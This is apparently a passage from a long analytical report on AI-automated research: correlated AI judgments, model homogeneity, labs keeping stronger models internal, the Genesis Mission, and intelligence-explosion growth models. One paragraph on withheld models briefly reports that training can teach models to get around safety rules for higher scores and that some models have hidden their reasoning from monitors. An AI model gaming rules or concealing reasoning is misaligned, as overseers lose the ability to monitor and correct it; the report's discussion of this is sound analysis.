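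The model also assumes that everyone agrees on which approach is more promising. If the newcomer had thought B was more promising, it would have chosen B. A model in which all firms hold the same beliefs can't explain why Haloid licensed Carlson's process when most other companies saw little in it. But rivals that get their advice from the same AI may agree much more often than companies did in the 1940s, and would then behave more like the firms in the model.

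Alzheimer's research shows the risk of basing many projects on the same theory. Of 125 drug projects that firms began between 1998 and 2008, 39% were based on the theory that a protein called beta-amyloid causes the disease, and another 18% on a single alternative theory. Drugs that target beta-amyloid have since brought very modest benefits. If the theory is wrong, nearly all of these drugs will fail, however well designed they are.

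Arora and colleagues compare Pfizer, which started six Alzheimer's projects in 2007 and 2008, with 18 firms that started one each. Two of Pfizer's six projects targeted beta-amyloid (33%), compared with eight of the other firms' 18 projects (44%). This fits their argument but is weak evidence for it, because if one more of Pfizer's six projects had targeted beta-amyloid, Pfizer's share would have been higher than the other firms', at 50%.

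### Evidence from 49,866 drug projects

The main evidence in *If You Had One Shot* comes from data on 49,866 early-stage drug projects that 3,845 firms began between 1996 and 2023. Arora and colleagues treated each class of drugs in each year as a separate market and looked at which biological targets the firms had chosen.

In markets where firms ran more projects each, the targets were more varied. The paper's figures all point in this direction, but the size of the effect is unclear because they conflict. The increase in variety associated with one extra project per firm is more than three standard deviations in the abstract and 1.65 in the results section, while the estimate and standard deviation in the tables imply only about 0.8.

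Markets with more varied targets were also more likely to have at least one project reach human trials. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety went with a rise of 25.9 percentage points according to the abstract, but 20.3 according to the introduction. The tables imply about 20 points without adjustment for the number of firms, projects and targets in a market, and 26 to 29 points with it. Either rise would be substantial, given that 62% of all the markets had at least one such project.

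Firms with only one project in a market introduced new targets more often. Since 2005, 54.9% of their projects aimed at a target that nobody had tried for that class of drugs, compared with 45.9% for firms with several projects. Larger programs seem to have added variety mostly by returning to known targets that others had neglected. A controller that absorbed all these firms would need another source of new targets.

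These correlations could have another explanation. A field with many scientific leads might attract both larger programs and a wider range of targets. Arora and colleagues reply that more leads should also make the average project more successful, but the average success rate was slightly lower where firms ran more projects. However, that difference disappeared when they accounted for how quickly scientists were discovering new targets, though they could do this for only about a third of the markets.

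Arora and colleagues included only markets with at least two firms, and the average market had about nine. The average firm started just 1.2 projects per market each year. The results therefore suggest that it helps if some competing firms can run two or three experiments. They can't show what would happen if one organization ran every experiment and had no competitors.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

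Rivals are most useful when they disagree. Suppose five funders judge projects independently, and each has a 30% chance of backing a good but unusual project. The chance that all five reject it is about 17% (0.7⁵), so the project has about an 83% chance of finding at least one backer. If all five reason identically, that chance falls to 30%. Mistakes that judges tend to share because they reason alike are called correlated errors.

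Independent funders also let through more bad projects. If each funder has a 10% chance of backing a bad project, the chance that at least one of five backs it is 41% if they are independent and 10% if they are identical. This is the trade-off in Sah and Stiglitz's 1986 model of polyarchies and hierarchies. Here too, the extra backing is worthwhile only if good projects earn much more than bad ones lose.

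Real funders' judgments are usually neither identical nor fully independent. If the five funders shared a single verdict on half of all projects and judged the other half independently, a good unusual project would have a 57% chance of being funded and a bad one a 25% chance.

Copies of an AI model don't always give the same answer, because developers usually build some randomness into a model's answers. Asking the model five times helps if it has a 30% chance of approving a good unusual project each time. But if it always approves the same 30% of these projects and rejects the other 70%, no number of copies would do better than one.

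Trammell thinks today's models are closer to the second case. He writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as intelligent as Einstein, the copies would have very similar biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it.

Rivals can share this weakness. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that when many organizations use the same model, they can make systematically correlated errors. So separate ownership helps only to the extent that owners use different models, give them different information or are willing to ignore their advice.

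### Is AI making research more alike?

Several large studies suggest that AI is already narrowing what scientists work on. Hao and colleagues' study of 41.3 million papers found a 4.6% fall in the range of topics and a 22% fall in engagement between scientists, according to the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. Scientists who used AI received nearly five times as many citations as other scientists and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. A scientist may therefore have good reason to use AI even if science as a whole becomes narrower. But most of the AI in the study was conventional machine learning, so the result is only a rough guide to what AI scientists would do.

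Dolan (2026), in *Scientists who use AI propose less distinctive ideas for federal research grants*, reports on a more recent study of US government grant applications, published in the journal *PNAS*. It found that scientists who used generative AI tended to propose topics closer to recently funded projects. At the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of America's medical research, applications with heavy AI use won grants more often, and the resulting papers were modestly more routine.

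The applications may have won because AI made them clearer, not because they were less original. Either way, scientists could learn that familiar ideas written with AI get funded. An AI trained on successful applications could learn the same thing, and under a single controller, no other funder would reward anything different.

*When AI Meets Science* (2026), a study of 227 million scholarly works, found that research using AI was concentrated on a few topics with close ties to computer science. Scientists may use AI most where it works best, so this concentration doesn't necessarily mean that AI narrowed the range of research.

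There is also evidence that language models have not caused a general narrowing of research. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined about 2.5 million papers published from 2015 to 2025 for changes including a loss of topic diversity. Many established trends continued after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The study covers only about three years of widespread use, mostly of AI as an assistant to people, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect later.

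### When thousands of rivals follow one success

Rivals can also lose variety for reasons other than their use of AI tools. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) used 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025 to measure how unevenly the field divided its attention among topics. On their scale, 0 means every topic gets an equal share and 1 means a single topic gets everything. The figure stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Over the whole period, more than half of the researchers' 919,000 moves between subfields were into AI.

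These figures show scientists crowding into AI as a research subject, not the effect of using it as a tool. Thousands of separate universities and companies converged on one successful approach without being told to, so having many rivals does not guarantee variety.

But Lu and colleagues also point out that, for decades, most of the field had given up on the approach that now dominates AI. It survived because some researchers could keep working on it anyway. A controller that followed expert opinion might have ended that work long before 2017.

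Lu and colleagues argue that success can use up the variety of ideas needed for the next breakthrough. They counted the nouns that appeared regularly in the papers' summaries, treating each as an idea. The number of new ideas rose after each breakthrough, then fell, and it fell more steeply after the Transformer than after the 2012 breakthrough. Counting nouns is a crude way to count ideas, and there is too little data from the years since 2022 to be conclusive.

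They report a similar cycle in structural biology after AlphaFold. Sun and colleagues found that AlphaFold drew biologists toward unfamiliar proteins. The two findings could both be right, because biologists might study more unfamiliar proteins while using a smaller range of ideas.

In a simulation by Lu and colleagues, 100 scientists wrote papers and reviewed one another's, and five wrote far more than the rest. When scientists who submitted more papers also did more of the reviewing, the accepted papers clustered around a few people's tastes. Lu and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a forecast. An AI that reviewed every proposal for a controller would have even more influence than those five scientists.

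### Do different models have different ideas?

Rivals could use models from different companies, but this would help only if the models produced different ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, suggests that they often don't. The researchers gave more than 70 models requests with no single right answer and found that the models tended to repeat themselves and one another, sometimes in the same words. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

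In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a similar request to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, but the models also used 36 other comparisons, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Of the 12 topics they tried, time was also one of those with the least varied answers.

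Schaeffer and colleagues also criticize how the original study measured similarity. That study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be less alike. By its standard, 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas would count as highly similar. The original study's pairs met the standard two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is probably real. Neither study collected answers from people, who might also give similar answers, such as that time is a river.

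The rare answers may matter most for research, since a laboratory with enough capacity could test all 37 ideas. But many of them came from models that listed several metaphors instead of giving just one. When a model gave only one metaphor, it was a river 85% of the time. If three companies' models each independently had that chance, all three would give the river in about 61% of cases. So rivals that could run only one experiment each might all run the same one, even with different models.

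*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) tested models on scientific ideas instead of metaphors. The models proposed ideas based on recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and 6,749 of the papers' authors rated them. Models that answered without reasoning produced a narrow set of similar ideas, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, explored a wider range. This suggests that some of the similarity is a weakness of older models.

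However, none of the models proposed without prompting that something would have no effect, which human scientists do more readily. Showing that a popular treatment does nothing can save other laboratories years of work. A controller and its rivals would all miss such ideas if they let models like these choose their hypotheses.

The human judges were also biased: they preferred ideas that resembled their own, and they cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. Human funders are therefore not fully independent judges either, which may help explain why so many turned Carlson down. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, worked on this study and on those by Hao and Lu and their colleagues, so the three studies are less independent than if separate groups had done them.

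### Building AI teams that disagree

A controller doesn't have to use identical copies. Trammell accepts that a group of AI agents is much less varied today than a human team of the same size, but he expects this to reverse eventually, because developers can change a neural network far more than anyone can change a human brain. They could train each copy further on different material, or let it keep learning from its own work. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) similarly argues that the evidence of narrowing is about current tools, and that more capable systems might compensate by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods.

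In Alzheimer's research, for example, a controller could assign only two of ten teams to beta-amyloid and tell the others to assume that it doesn't cause the disease. It could train one team mainly on failed experiments and another on research from outside medicine. Nobody can order competing drug companies to avoid the most popular target. If the teams did think differently, a controller might achieve more variety than a market in which every firm chose the same target.

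Schaeffer and colleagues came closest to testing this. They found that changing the instructions reliably made models' answers more varied, but they did not follow teams of AI agents through a whole research project. More varied ideas are also not necessarily better, since adding bad ideas increases variety too.

No one seems to have published a direct test of whether many AI copies under one controller search as well as many rivals. Such a test would give the same problem and computing budget to three groups of AI agents: identical copies, copies that developers had deliberately made different, and agents from separate companies that kept their plans secret. Researchers would then count how many different approaches each group tried and how many worked.

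Even if such teams worked well, the controller would have to let them act on their disagreements. Suppose it has five independent teams, each with a 30% chance of supporting a good unusual project. If any team can fund a project alone, the project has an 83% chance of being funded, the same as with five independent funders. But if headquarters must also approve it, and has a 30% chance of doing so, the overall chance falls to 25%. This is lower than the 30% chance if headquarters decided alone, because the project must also win support from a team.

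A controller's teams may also become more alike as they share what they learn. One of the controller's main advantages over rivals is that it can put every result in a common database. But if an approach does well early on, all the teams will see this and may switch to it, as computer scientists did with the Transformer. The controller could share the results of failed experiments but keep each team's opinions and early successes private for a while. This would preserve some variety but slow down teams that could have built on those successes. Secrecy among rivals has much the same benefit and drawback, although rivals usually hide their failures too.

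A controller would also find it hard to vary an assumption that nobody has noticed. A controller in the 1940s might have set up ten teams to develop an office copier, each with a different chemical for treating the paper. If everyone assumed that a copier needed treated paper, none of the teams would have arrived at Carlson's machine. Random differences in training might lead one team to question the assumption, but the controller would then have to resist correcting what looked like a mistake.

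Rivals can also fail to notice a shared assumption, especially if they all license the same AI. If that AI made every funding decision, Carlson would have the same 30% chance with five such firms as with a single judge, and a controller with five truly different teams could do much better. The firms' different customers, data and owners would give them some protection, since any owner could overrule the AI without asking the others. The amount of protection depends on how often owners would follow their own judgment over that of a system that is usually right.

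## Is automated research concentrating innovation in few hands?

If many companies license the same AI, its supplier can influence a great deal of research without owning a laboratory. Concentration can therefore arise in the supply of advanced AI, in the research people do with it, and in the resulting products. In late 2026, a handful of companies led in supplying advanced AI. Their models had produced the most famous new results in mathematics, but the companies sold very little outside software.

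### Supply, research and products

The supply of AI can be concentrated without innovation being concentrated, and vice versa. If one company sold its model to 1,000 drug companies, new drugs could still come from all 1,000. If 20 companies sold equally good models but one drug company held all the useful patient data, most new drugs might come from that company.

Epoch AI maintains an index of how capable each AI model is. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a gap of between four and 14 months. Epoch AI also compares closed models, which run only on computers their developers control or approve, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average.

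Research is harder to measure, because AI may have done anything from correcting a paper's spelling to designing its experiments. In mathematics, the most important AI results come from very few places. An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture, and *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI use is much more widespread elsewhere in science. The scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey, most of whom presumably worked outside the AI companies, were already saving time with it.

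Products are the least concentrated of the three. AI companies sell chatbots and coding tools, but none of the leading ones seems to have brought a drug to market. Even Isomorphic Labs had not started its first trials by mid-November 2026.

### Models that stay inside the company

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some want to reserve future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

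In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on one such model. Anthropic called it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's report.

Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. The general public can use Claude Fable 5, which blocks high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Only a small number of trusted partners can use Mythos 5, which lacks some of these blocks. A biologist outside that group may therefore be unable to do research that a partner can do with the same model.

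Withholding models undermines the assumption that rivals have the same AI. A company with a much better model could out-research its competitors even if centralization added nothing. The size of this advantage is unclear. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1, which it released, was speeding up the company's AI research only in line with existing trends, but its unreleased models might speed it up more.

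The companies say they withhold models for safety reasons. Training by trial and error can teach a model to get around safety rules when cheating earns a higher score, and some advanced models have hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them. But a company that doesn't trust a model enough to sell it may not trust it with a laboratory either. The thezvi commentary describes a "Model 1" that Anthropic did not expect to use widely even internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

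Withholding a model for safety concentrates research as much as withholding it for profit, at least while the restriction lasts. Mills describes a possible compromise in which companies keep the models but sell products built on them for science, mathematics and business. Outsiders would benefit from the models, but the companies would decide which uses to offer.

### When is a model worth more unsold?

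A company might also keep a model to itself because using it could earn more than selling access. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that this depends on how far ahead the company is.

Suppose a model saves each of 10,000 customers $1 million a year. If no other model comes close, its owner might charge half of that and earn $5 billion a year. Now suppose a competitor offers a model that saves each customer $900,000 and is almost free. Customers will pay at most about $100,000 a year for the better model, so its owner can earn no more than about $1 billion a year by selling it. The owner would then do better to keep the model to itself if it can earn more than that from products that competitors couldn't make with the weaker model.

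When several companies have equally good models, each gains little by withholding its own because customers can go elsewhere. Big Technology therefore expects companies to sell models when they have a long lead and to compete on products when they have no lead. It places OpenAI and Anthropic in between, with narrow leads that might tempt them to keep their best models to themselves.

The argument is weakest when one company has a long lead. That company could charge high prices for its model, but it could also make products that nobody could match. It might still sell access because it lacked the staff, factories and licenses to enter more than a few industries at once. If AI could do most of the staff's work, that reason would matter less.

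An AI company's incentive to keep a model to itself also depends on the type of work. Abramovitch (2026), in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, uses the example of financial trading, where an advantage loses value when others share it. If many traders notice that a share is too cheap, they bid up its price until little profit remains. Abramovitch claims that the total value of such an advantage is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. If one firm could make $100 million from it, five firms would make $20 million between them, or $4 million each. An AI company that sold its model to those five firms would therefore earn at most $20 million, even if it could take all their profits, while it could earn five times as much by keeping the model and trading for itself.

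Abramovitch gives no data for this exact proportion, and it would not hold for most research. A hospital loses nothing when a bank uses the same coding model, and two drug companies working on different diseases barely compete. A developer has the most reason to keep a model to itself when the model's users would compete for the same thing, such as a profitable trade or the first patent on a drug.

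Companies that withheld their models would also give up a lot of money. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion in August and credited its growth to coding and other agent tasks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected the idea of withholding the best models. In an interview quoted by Big Technology, he said that "concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing". A company could instead keep each model to itself for a few months and then sell it. Abramovitch believes that AI companies already hold models back for longer than safety testing requires.

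### AI companies move into medicine

AI companies have another reason to enter new industries. A business that uses AI to replace a call-center worker won't pay more than the worker cost, whereas a new drug can earn billions. Sally Epstein, who works with the investment firm Cambridge Innovation Capital, argues that AI companies need markets like the one for new drugs to justify their enormous valuations.

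In April 2026 Anthropic bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for $400 million to develop AI models for biology. Nvidia and the drug company Eli Lilly announced a $1 billion partnership in January to connect automated laboratories with AI models. Isomorphic Labs designs its own drugs and has agreements with Lilly and Novartis. OpenAI has mainly sold tools, including GPT-Rosalind, a model for molecular biology.

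Epstein describes four businesses that could result. An AI company could license its models to drug companies, or it could design molecules and share the income from them. It could offer all the early stages of drug discovery as a single service. Or it could own the laboratories and data and do as much as possible itself. Only the last comes close to centralized innovation, because in the others independent drug companies still decide at least some of what to develop, and several can use the same supplier.

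So far the deals have mostly created partnerships. An exception is Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, which had been independent. Shapiro's presumption that a merger reduces innovation might apply if Coefficient's work competed with Anthropic's research. But Coefficient may achieve more with Anthropic's models and computers than it could have alone.

Epstein thinks the same commercial reasoning applies to batteries, catalysts and new materials, but that most of the investment is going into biology. Materials companies also face the same slow tests as everyone else.

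### The cost of staying at the frontier

The high cost of computing keeps most newcomers from developing leading models. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate that the cost of training one has multiplied by 2.4 every year since 2016. At that rate, if training a leading model costs $1 billion now, it would cost nearly $14 billion in three years. Forecasters expected the four largest cloud computing companies to spend $665 billion on data centers and other investments in 2026.

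Money alone may not be enough, because advanced chips are scarce. AI used 9% of the output of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's N3 manufacturing process in 2025, and one forecast put that share at 60% for 2026 and 90% for 2027. Nvidia and the large cloud companies have contracts for several years of supply, which a newcomer could not quickly match. Garicano and Saa-Requejo add that even Meta and xAI have found it hard to keep up with the best models despite almost unlimited resources.

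But the leaders' advantage in money is much larger than their advantage in models. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, about 4% as much. Chinese models were still only months behind, although the Chinese figure leaves out government funding.

High costs can also hurt the leaders. The British company EMI invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, and its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979. By 1980 the company needed rescuing because it had spent all its scanner revenue on staying ahead. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the same could happen to AI companies, with most of the profit going to chipmakers and to businesses that learn to use AI well. If so, the supply of computing would be more concentrated than the supply of models.

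### The Genesis Mission

The US government has its own program to organize research around AI. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to make American research twice as productive within ten years.

The mission's central platform connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, data and manufacturing equipment, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform*. *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Platform Demo at Technology Summit* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that it will also give researchers access to simulation agents, the national laboratories' datasets and private companies' leading AI models. Users can connect their own tools. In July 2026 the mission's consortium included all 17 of the department's national laboratories and 41 companies and nonprofits (Department of Energy, 2026).

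Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission under the White House's overall leadership. More than 15 federal agencies contribute money, data or facilities. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the government chooses the main goals, which include finding cures for childhood cancers, improving the power grid and designing parts for nuclear weapons faster. *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, pointed out that it was unclear how the government would choose future goals.

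Within those goals, researchers propose their own projects. The mission selected 297 in its first year. In October it awarded 12 of them a total of $159 million, or about $13 million each, to expand their work. The leaders of these 12 include a fusion company, MIT, Harvard and two national laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

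Genesis therefore has only partial control over research. It chooses goals and distributes money and equipment, but it doesn't employ all the researchers or own the AI models they use. Researchers at a small university could gain access to computers and data that only a large company could otherwise afford. But an early analysis, BISI's *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research*, predicted that the first benefits would go mainly to large institutions. It also found that the executive order lacked public rules on who could use the data and who would own the results. Those rules will strongly affect how concentrated innovation becomes, because they determine whether other researchers can build on a discovery.

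The budget is smaller than the announcements suggest. The National Science Foundation, NASA and other federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, but total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026) in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, partly as computing power and access to models.

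*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. In November, a Senate committee proposed a limit of about $468 million for the department's Genesis work, while Isomorphic Labs announced that it had raised $5 billion.

Gil told Wilkinson that lack of money was limiting the mission's impact. He also wants Congress to pass a law that would help the mission survive changes of government, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Gil disputed claims that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). If agencies do reserve more of a shrinking budget for the mission's goals, less will be left for other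 projects.

A separate proposal could centralize American science much more than Genesis does. It would let political appointees choose which research receives federal grants, a decision that now depends largely on reviews by other scientists. Thousands of scientists have objected. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended the change to lawmakers by arguing that too few grants now support groundbreaking ideas. He may be right that reviewers are too cautious, but an appointee who made the final decision on every grant could stop all federal agencies from funding an unusual idea.

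The mission has produced few results so far. In June, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, announced an experimental flight vehicle called Aires Tide (NNSA, 2026). The agency used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to get from design to flight testing faster and more cheaply, and called Aires Tide the platform's first tangible demonstration. This fits the earlier pattern of governments doing best with military goals. The government selected most of the civilian projects in July or later, so their researchers have had little time to discover anything.

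### How AI spreads beyond the leaders

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its developers to others who copy it, buy it or rediscover it. AI has been spreading quickly in all three ways.

Several companies have developed advanced models independently. Big Technology estimates that five to seven may be close to the frontier, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Chinese developers add to the competition by releasing open-weight models. Cloutier and colleagues think two of these, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the leading closed models. By contrast, they think nobody used R1, the Chinese model that caused a sensation in January 2025, for economically valuable work.

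Open models also limit what the leaders can charge. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5, which cost $1.15 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), with Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $25. Opus was the better model, but a customer who didn't need the extra quality could save about 95%. Switching is easy because most businesses can change the model behind their software without losing their data.

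Being four months behind matters more in some kinds of research than in others. If two groups are racing to prove a theorem, four months may decide who proves it first. In a ten-year drug program, four months would make little difference unless the newer model led to a much better choice of drug.

The gap may also be larger than it looks. One reader of Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay argued that Chinese developers had exaggerated their models' performance, and that independent US government tests showed the models falling further behind. The reader had helped write a proposal for a European AI laboratory but had since become skeptical of strategies that rely on open models.

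Outside scientists can also buy access to the leading models, either directly or through programs such as Genesis, so more people can do research with the models than can build them. But buyers depend on the supplier's prices and rules. The restrictions on biology in Claude Fable 5 show that those rules can affect legitimate research as well as dangerous uses.

Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities by using it. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains another model on its answers. Abramovitch says this lets open-source developers catch up with the frontier in six to 12 months, although he doesn't show how much of their progress comes from distillation rather than their own research. Companies that build products on other firms' models can also record which answers users prefer and train their own models on those choices.

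Outsiders can't copy a model they can't use, so withholding a model prevents copying as well as sales. It can also make comparisons of public models misleading. Suppose the leading companies use each new model internally for six months before releasing it. Open models that are four months behind the companies' public models would then be ten months behind their internal ones. If the companies stopped releasing new models, open models would soon appear to catch up, even if the real gap was growing.

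### Do scarce assets or fast innovation decide who wins?

Economists have proposed two theories that point to different outcomes. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, predict a few powerful AI companies. They start from the idea that an innovator can profit by preventing others from copying the innovation or by controlling something else that competitors need to use it. They doubt that patents and secrecy will keep competitors out of AI for long, so they expect the second to matter more.

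Azoulay and colleagues list six such assets: computing power, systems for serving models to many users, safety procedures, performance tests, private training data, and user data that helps improve the model. An early leader can build up several of these at once. For example, more users bring more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. They expect most newcomers to build products on top of a few companies' models, much as app developers depend on Apple and Google.

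In an essay from around 2024, Azoulay and colleagues suggested that one large company might prevent this outcome by giving its models away. They considered Meta the best candidate but doubted that it would continue to do so. In April 2026, Meta released its Muse Spark model through a paid or controlled service and did not let outsiders download it, according to Epoch AI's list. But Chinese companies have continued to release open models, so the market has stayed more open than Meta's choice alone would suggest.

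*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents a model in which AI makes monopolies end sooner. Each firm innovates by combining existing ideas. Combining similar ideas, such as two types of battery, is likely to work but brings a small improvement. Combining very different ideas, such as a battery and a biological process, is less likely to work but brings a larger improvement if it does. A firm that succeeds has a monopoly until the next innovation replaces its own.

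AI makes all ideas easier to combine, especially those from distant fields, but it also helps a firm's competitors. If innovations arrive at random once every ten years on average, a monopoly lasts ten years on average. If AI triples that rate, the average monopoly lasts about three years and four months.

Automation can change the kind of research that firms do. Under some conditions, firms pursue bolder research as AI takes over the first research tasks. Beyond a certain level of automation, the prospect of losing their monopoly sooner outweighs AI's help, and they turn to smaller improvements. Knowledge can still keep growing because innovations come more often. But Bazzichi and colleagues find conditions in which a planner would improve outcomes by ordering bolder research than the firms would choose. Faster competition is therefore not always an argument against central control, though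 whoever is in control would have to know which bold projects to order.

Shorter monopolies also don't necessarily give an industry more competitors. An industry could have a new monopoly every three years and still have only one at a time. If the same AI company won each one, innovation would be very concentrated despite the rapid changes.

The two theories could both be right, because they describe different markets. A few companies might control the supply of AI while the drug companies that buy it quickly overtake one another. They would conflict if AI companies entered the drug business and denied competitors their best models. Bazzichi and colleagues assume that any firm can start doing research if it expects to profit, but that would no longer be true if newcomers couldn't get competitive AI.

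Some observations would help to show which theory describes automated research better:

| What to observe | Would favor Azoulay and colleagues | Would favor Bazzichi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the best models | AI companies keep them for years | Outside firms can use them within months |
| New AI developers | Only firms with huge computing resources can compete | Newcomers catch up with much less computing |
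| Owners of new drugs and materials | AI companies and a few partners own a growing share | Many independent firms develop them with purchased AI |
| Time before a better product replaces the leading one | It stays the same or grows | It gets shorter |
| Winners of successive innovations | The same firms keep winning | New firms often replace the leaders |

In late 2026 the evidence on access was mixed. AI companies sold very capable models but kept stronger ones for internal use. Low prices and the small measured gap between open and closed models favored competition, while the chip shortage favored established companies. Evidence on drugs will take much longer, because a drug that an AI company started designing in 2026 would reach patients between 2036 and 2041 at the usual pace.

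## Could a lead in automated research become lasting economic dominance?

Most technological leads fade as competitors copy, buy or rediscover the technology. A lead in automated research might last longer, because the leader can use its AI to develop better AI and pull further ahead. To gain lasting economic dominance, though, the leader would also have to use that AI to produce chips, build factories and win customers before anyone caught up.

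### How AI research could speed itself up

When AI software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more AI researchers, who can then improve the software again. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Doubling the number of researchers also less than doubles the pace of research, because they can't divide the work perfectly. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord analyzes an equation from growth economics that includes both effects. With simpler letters, it gives the growth rate of AI's efficiency, g, as:

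g = k × C^p × A^(p − h)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, C is computing power and k is a constant. The number p measures how well research divides among researchers (it is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research), and h measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

With a fixed amount of computing power, progress speeds up if p is greater than h and slows down if p is smaller. If p is 0.8, h is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next two would take about 10 and 8 months. If h were 1.1 instead, they would take about 15 and 18 months.

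Taken literally, the first of these examples makes AI infinitely efficient after a little over five years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Developers need time to train and test each new generation of AI, and he shows that growth can't become infinite unless that time shrinks toward zero. AI could still improve faster and faster for a while, and that may be enough to give a leader lasting dominance.

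### What more computing power would change

If p is 0.8, doubling the number of chips makes progress about 74% faster. A growing supply of chips can therefore keep AI improving even if h is greater than p, while a developer with a fixed supply has to rely on better software alone.

Researchers disagree about whether better software would be enough without more chips. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, found in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing. It concluded that fully automated research could produce far better AI within months on the same chips.

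*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a less certain answer by separating two kinds of progress. AI has to learn to do more of the tasks in AI research, or the tasks left to humans will slow down the rest. It also has to do each task with less computing power, or the same chips will have to cover more and more tasks. For progress to keep accelerating, doubling the total research effort must more than double the results of both kinds.

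Tadepalli's best estimate is that it multiplies doublings by 3.45 for the range of tasks, but by only 1.07 for efficiency, where the plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that drew the uncertain numbers at random, progress kept accelerating 49% of the time. The model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments or for training new models could still stop the acceleration.

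*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to chip-making and the rest of the economy. In their model, better AI speeds up research on both software and chips, and the extra output pays for more chips and research. Growth keeps accelerating if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same researchers, gives a simpler version of the condition, which is that each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

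They calculate that AI would have to do only 13% of the tasks in every sector to meet this condition. AI may already do more than that in software, but surely not in construction or nursing. Automating chip research counts about ten times as much as automating ordinary production. In one simulation, AI did all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and growth became infinite within six years.

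Both results assume that plentiful AI work can make up for slow human work. Davidson and colleagues accept that human bottlenecks are important, but find that growth could still accelerate if AI took over new tasks quickly enough. They also warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough, judgment-based odds that different kinds of improvement could each sustain the acceleration alone: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. Producing more chips has the highest odds, but chip factories take years to build, while software can improve within weeks. This is a problem for a company that wants to move quickly.

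### Does faster progress make a lead last?

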